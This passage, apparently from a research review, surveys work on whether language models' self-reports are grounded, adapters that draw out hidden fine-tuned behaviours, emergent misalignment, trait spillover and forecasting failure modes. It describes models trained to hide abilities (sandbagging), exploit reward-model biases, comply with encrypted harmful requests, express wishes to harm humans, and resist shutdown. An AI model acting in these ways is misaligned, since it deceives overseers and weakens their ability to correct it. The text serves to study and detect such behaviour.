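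Next, the researchers looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't depend on reading the reports. If the same part of a model produces both its choices and its descriptions of them, the descriptions are more likely to be grounded. Sherburn and colleagues had suggested a similar test in 2024. Atkinson and colleagues carried it out in four steps:

1. They took the model from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained a small new adapter on each, using the same data about one new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one from step 3,000 gave accurate reports.
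2. They gradually turned each new adapter from off to on, and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the model's choices.
3. They did the same for the model's reports.
4. They compared the two lists of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, contributions to both choices and reports peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choices peaked at layer 49.

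These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked the parts of each adapter by importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

No one can yet use the similarity score to decide whether to believe a particular model, because the scores of faithful and unfaithful models overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be giving correct descriptions for unrelated reasons. Also, all the faithful models were built on the version from step 3,000 and all the unfaithful ones on the version from step 1,000, so other differences between these versions could have contributed to the result. Among 100 characters within the version from step 1,000,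 similarity was only weakly correlated with faithfulness (0.20, interval 0.01 to 0.38).

Such a test is appealing because it could apply to reports that nobody can check, or that people can't understand. So far it has worked only for simple preferences whose true values the researchers knew.

### Training models to report what they have learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe what fine-tuning had taught them. Goel and colleagues had tried this in 2025, but their method didn't extend to unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. The new method has four steps:

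1. Researchers fine-tune hundreds of copies of one language model, here Llama 3.3 70B, to have known behaviours, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling.
2. They train a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour.
3. They train the adapter further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.
4. They add the adapter to another fine-tuned version of the same model and ask about its behaviour.

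The main tests used models that other researchers had created, or that followed other researchers' methods:

| Models tested | Measure | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide a worrying behaviour | An AI investigator identifies the behaviour in ten guesses | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| Nine models trained to comply with encrypted harmful requests | One of five summarised guesses is right | 58% | not given |
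| One model with 52 known behaviours | Behaviours admitted in answer to 100 questions | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| Two models trained to hide their abilities | Responses that mention hiding abilities | 33.0% | 15.8% for similar models that don't hide them |

Most of these measures are generous because they allow several guesses. The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models in the first row, but someone who didn't already know the answer would have had to pick the correct description out from the wrong ones.

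False reports are a serious problem. If one model in ten hid its abilities and the rates in the last row held, only about 19% of responses that mentioned hiding abilities would come from a model that was hiding them. Asking a model many questions and comparing how often it mentions hiding abilities with how often other models do would be more informative than believing any single response. Shenoy and colleagues also found that when they added the adapter to the original model, it often reported behaviours the model didn't have, and these tended to come from the adapter's own training.

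The choice of training examples also affected true reports. In one comparison, adding models with harmless behaviours to the adapter's training reduced how often it revealed harmful ones from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suggest that this training biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. Its reports therefore depend on its own inductive bias as well as on the model it describes.

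The adapter seems to draw out information the model already contains. In a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the internal values at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. That change is too simple to teach the model much about itself. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces introspection, and they didn't test for grounding.

The model with 52 known behaviours is the most informative case for predicting what a model will do in new situations. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, which automatically scores a language model's answers during training. With the adapter, it reported 15 behaviours it had learned directly and one it had only generalised to. But it never reported the aim behind all 52, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Someone who had only the 16 reported behaviours would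 have to infer that aim from what they had in common before using it to predict how the model would respond to a newly discovered bias.

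## Can anyone foresee how a model will generalise before it is trained?

Developers usually find out how a model generalises by training and testing it. If they could predict the result from the training data, they could change the data before creating a model that behaves badly. Fine-tuning has produced results that even specialists didn't expect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and discovered by accident that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some responses expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training "emergent misalignment".

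Other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect occurs in models of different families and sizes, but researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper cites evidence that the usual score can change substantially when researchers apply a different judge or threshold to the same answers, and that the score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

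The training data alone don't determine how a model will generalise, as with the labelled oatmeal bowls. A dataset of insecure programs fits both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm the user in any way possible". An explanation of emergent misalignment has to identify what makes models generalise so broadly, and should predict when they won't.

### Rival explanations

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the effect in terms of characters. To predict its training text, a language model has to model many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training on conversations refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, since training should make the Assistant more like that character. A person who puts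 security flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in general.

Suppose a model initially treats the Assistant as honest with 95% probability and malicious with 5%. An honest assistant would write a certain flawed program 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the flawed program raises the probability of malice from 5% to 72%. On the persona account, fine-tuning has a similar effect, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

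The account also covers results that don't involve malice. Models trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this.

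Soligo and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the internal values of models that had become misaligned after training on different datasets. They found that the misalignment corresponded to nearly the same direction in each model. If so, removing the direction found with one dataset should reduce the misalignment caused by another. In later work, they argued that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task, which would be an inductive bias towards the broader pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report a result that fits this. They varied the learning schedule but didn't find a convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

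Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment depends on how close a new prompt is to the training prompts. They averaged the internal values that an untuned model produced for the prompts in a harmful dataset, then measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from this average. After fine-tuning, answers to the closer prompts tended to be more "evil", as scored by another language model. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that internal values from before fine-tuning could predict how well-behaved a model's answers would be afterwards.

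The correlation of −0.73 is probably somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues used the layer with the strongest correlation in each model and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. In three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to misbehave.

Distance also can't indicate whether misalignment will appear, only where. The main results compare only prompts, so they leave out the most important part of the explanation, which is the answers the model was trained on. If we replaced the bad medical advice with good advice on the same questions, every distance would stay the same, but the model presumably wouldn't become evil.

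The same experiments are strong evidence against a single direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

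Li and colleagues also reject the persona account. When they prompted models to act as evil characters, the evilness of the answers was unrelated to distance, so fine-tuning must do something other than switch the model completely to an evil character. Marks and colleagues, however, describe training as raising the probability of several characters, including a malicious one and a sarcastic one, rather than as a complete switch. They still need to explain why the new character appears more on prompts that resemble the training prompts.

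The effect of the data's format is also hard to predict. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice datasets as code and code datasets as advice, without changing the content, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This may be because a false medical rule inside a program suggests a careless character rather than a malicious one, but that explanation is easier to give after seeing the result than before.

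### Changing the outcome

A correct explanation should show how to prevent the effect. Inoculation prompting is one method that works. Researchers keep the insecure code but change the training prompts to ask for it explicitly, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. The persona account explains this easily. If honest and malicious assistants would both write the insecure program 90% of the time when asked, the program is no evidence about character, and the probability of malice stays at 5%.

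Other explanations fit equally well. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers who introduced the method suggest that the request makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. A prompt that made flawed code likely without excusing it, such as one mentioning that the assistant's previous programs had also contained flaws, could help to separate these explanations. Another possibility is that the model learns to misbehave mainly on prompts that ask for misbehaviour. That would fit another finding by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The model was then misaligned only when the prompt contained the trigger.

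Casademunt and colleagues change the model's internal values instead of the prompts. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, blocks chosen concepts during training so that the model can't use them to fit the data. If blocking a concept prevents the unwanted generalisation, that is evidence that the concept contributed to it. But the results on misalignment directions suggest that researchers may have to find the right concept separately for each kind of dataset.

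*The Assistant Axis* reports that keeping a trained model's internal activations within a region associated with its usual character made its behaviour more stable, even against prompts designed to make it adopt another persona. This supports the idea that something like a persona affects behaviour, but the paper doesn't test what fine-tuning on a new dataset will do.

### Spillover between 24 traits

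Hunter and colleagues looked for unexpected generalisation systematically. They chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation, risk-taking and claiming to be sentient. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured how much the other 23 changed, which they call spillover. They used four methods:

- **System prompts** instructed the model to show the trait.
- **Examples in the prompt** showed the model eight answers with the trait.
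- **Fine-tuning** trained the model on 50 such answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** had the model write several answers to each question, and made those that scored highly for the trait more likely.

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, a version of it not yet trained as an assistant, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers didn't use every method on every model. They did 240 runs in total and excluded 24 that failed to strengthen the intended trait.

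A language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. Spillover from trait *A* to trait *B* is then

*S*(*A* → *B*) = *z*<sub>B</sub>(after strengthening *A*) − *z*<sub>B</sub>(before),

where *z*<sub>B</sub> is the average score for *B*, converted to log-odds and divided by its standard deviation. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 50 to 90 counts about as much as one from 90 to 99. Spillover was typically about a quarter of the effect on the intended trait.

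The researchers then compared ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning:

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
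| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from *B* to *A* | 0.18 |

The best method requires fine-tuning other models on the same data. This could help a developer who can experiment on small models before training a large one, but it doesn't predict anything from the data alone. System prompts need much less compute because they involve no training. Examples in the prompt predicted generalisation well for the version of Qwen that hadn't been trained as an assistant (0.67) but poorly for the ordinary version (0.16).

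The third row is perhaps the most surprising, because it does as well as system prompts while predicting the same change in *B* whichever trait the researchers strengthened. Much of the measured spillover is therefore drift, a general effect of fine-tuning that doesn't depend on the intended trait. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B tended to show less care for users and refuse fewer harmful requests. Across the 24 traits, its drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its earlier version, as if almost any fine-tuning undid some of its training as an assistant.

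Other effects did depend on the trait. Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 on the researchers' scale. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and the tendency to punish by 0.62. Developers therefore can't assume that strengthening a desirable trait will leave harmful ones unchanged.

Claude could read the definitions and questions for every trait, but not the results. In several conditions the researchers gave it a different theory of generalisation, and in others they told it to use any method or its intuition. No theory clearly improved its predictions. The models predicted their own spillover slightly less well than Claude did, getting the direction of change right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's best sets of predictions. Fine-tuned models can sometimes report preferences they have already acquired,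 but here the models had to predict the effects of training that hadn't happened yet.

These results are limited because each combination was run only once and some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap in meaning. The example answers also conveyed more than the intended trait, so the researchers couldn't separate the trait's effect from the effects of other features of the data.

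### What spillover means for the persona account

If fine-tuning selects among humanlike characters, traits that go together in people should also go together in models. Hunter and colleagues found some evidence for this. Predictions based on human psychology correlated with actual spillover at 0.32, and the traits formed a similar set of three clusters in all three models. One cluster contrasted agreeableness and care for users with spite and a tendency to punish.

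The exceptions are harder to explain. Going by human psychology, training for cooperation should make a model more agreeable, but it made the models less agreeable. Strengthening narcissism and power-seeking should reduce honesty and humility, but these barely changed. A defender of the persona account could say that the cooperative answers portrayed someone who goes along with anything. This may be true, but the account would need a way to identify the character from the data before anyone sees the result.

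The method used to induce a trait also matters. The spillover patterns from fine-tuning for a trait and from reinforcing the same trait correlated at only 0.42. They should have been more similar if the trait determined which character the model adopts. But the two methods give the model different evidence about its character, because fine-tuning uses answers written mostly by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on another model's ordinary answers shifted traits towards that model's, strongly for one source of answers and weakly for another. The persona account could therefore allow for differences between methods, but only if it covers everything the training answers convey, not just the intended trait.

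Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is "directionally correct" but far from complete. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. *The persona selection model*, the forum version of their proposal, asks whether models will remain persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning. Evidence from fine-tuning may not carry over to reinforcement learning because the two methods differ, though that difference doesn't answer the question.

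### Forecasting from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about the effects of fine-tuning. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, deception and resistance to being shut down. Each question asks how likely fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset is to increase one of these failure modes.

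To find the answers, the researchers gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, before and after fine-tuning them. In one question, a financial adviser asks whether it would be bold and smart to put all their savings into high-risk investments. Three of the possible replies are sensible, and the fourth is sycophantic because it praises the idea. The failure mode counts as having emerged if the model chooses such replies significantly more often after training, and if the increase is larger than it usually is when the same model trains on harmless data. Choosing from a list is only a proxy for what a model would write in a real conversation.

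The researchers developed their forecasting methods on 12 weaker models and tested them on five stronger ones with new datasets. This gave 426 test questions, and the failure mode emerged in 95 of them (22%). The main measure was AUROC, another name for the AUC that Huang and colleagues used, which here measures how well a forecaster ranks cases where the failure emerged above those where it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% and 30% to two cases where the failure emerged, and 50% and 10% to two where it didn't. Pairing each case from the first group with each from the second gives four pairs. Three are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

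| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be trained, predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make forecasts | 0.68 |
| How often the failure mode emerged in other training runs | 0.71 |
| Leading models shown how weaker models turned out after the same training | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
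| A formula combining the same four signals | 0.80 |

The models forecasting their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance. Chen and colleagues caution that these models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the result may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

The four signals in the best forecaster are all available before the new model is trained:

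- **Base rate:** how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode. One language model inspects the data and writes a short report, and another uses the report and some examples to give a score.
- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode.
- **Starting rate:** how often the model chooses the bad answer before training.

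A logistic regression, fitted to earlier results, turns these into a probability *p*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × starting rate

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, *p* is about 12%. If breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation higher, *p* rises to about 48%. Coherence and breadth are almost perfectly correlated, so the formula can't reliably separate their effects, and dropping coherence hardly changes the results. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that consistent data are safer.

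The formula also gives more accurate probabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol does with the same signals. Its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant forecast of 22%, which would have had an error of about 0.17.

### Forecasting from an untuned model

A forecaster that reads the data will miss anything its readers can't recognise. Some datasets that appear harmless, such as lists of numbers, can give a model a preference for a certain animal or politician. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict such effects without reading the data for meaning. They run an untuned model on the training examples, average the internal values it produces, and add a multiple of this average while the model answers test questions:

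new values = original values + *c* × average for the training data

The number *c* controls the strength of the change. The researchers tested the method on datasets built to give Qwen3-14B hidden preferences. The table shows how often the model named each item as its favourite:

| Item | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
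| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The paper describes these predictions as reliable in direction and size, but only the first two are close. For Reagan, the method predicted about 14% of the actual increase. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell almost to zero. Training on ordinary data also reduced that rate to 0.8%, so the fall seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning, like the drift that Hunter and colleagues found. The researchers also tried different values of *c* and reported the best result, but someone making a real forecast wouldn't know which result was best.

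The method detected changes that a keyword search and GPT-4o missed entirely, and took between a sixth and about a quarter of the computing time needed to train Qwen3-14B. It was less informative about insecure code. Training on insecure code raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 45.40%, but training on secure code raised it to 47.85%, so the flaws in the code don't seem to have caused the increase. The method predicted similar rates for both, 44.85% for insecure code and 45.05% for secure code.

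### Does a base rate explain anything?

The base rate of a failure mode got a higher AUROC than any leading model that forecast directly, but it contains no information about the dataset. Suppose sycophancy emerges after half of all training runs and resistance to shutdown after a tenth. Someone who knows only these rates can correctly rank most cases of sycophancy above most cases of resistance to shutdown, but can't tell which of two datasets will make a model sycophantic. When Chen and colleagues compared datasets within each failure mode, the AUROC for the base rate alone was exactly 0.5.

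Reading the data improved these comparisons. Within each failure mode, the base rate and starting rate together had an AUROC of 0.70, and adding breadth, which is judged from the data, raised it to 0.80. The formula therefore does more than repeat past frequencies, and it predicts that different data would lead to a different outcome. It is much less useful for predicting differences between models, because only the starting rate depends on the model, and its effect is small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is.

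If the formula has identified what causes the problem, removing the examples responsible should help. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to choose examples to remove from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and then fine-tuned models on the rest. Scores on the multiple-choice questions improved for all four models in the main test, but for GPT-4.1, removing the same number of examples at random improved scores more. In longer, open-ended conversations, removing the chosen examples had no clear benefit over keeping all the data. The method worked better when the researchers had deliberately made 10% of the examples sycophantic, reducing the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

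Even where the formula predicts well, it doesn't show why narrow data have broad effects. Chen and colleagues included breadth because earlier work had suggested that a misaligned persona causes the effect. Breadth did predict well how many failure modes would emerge after training on a dataset (a correlation of 0.79). But we would expect the same result without a persona if general misalignment is simply easier for models to learn than narrow misalignment.
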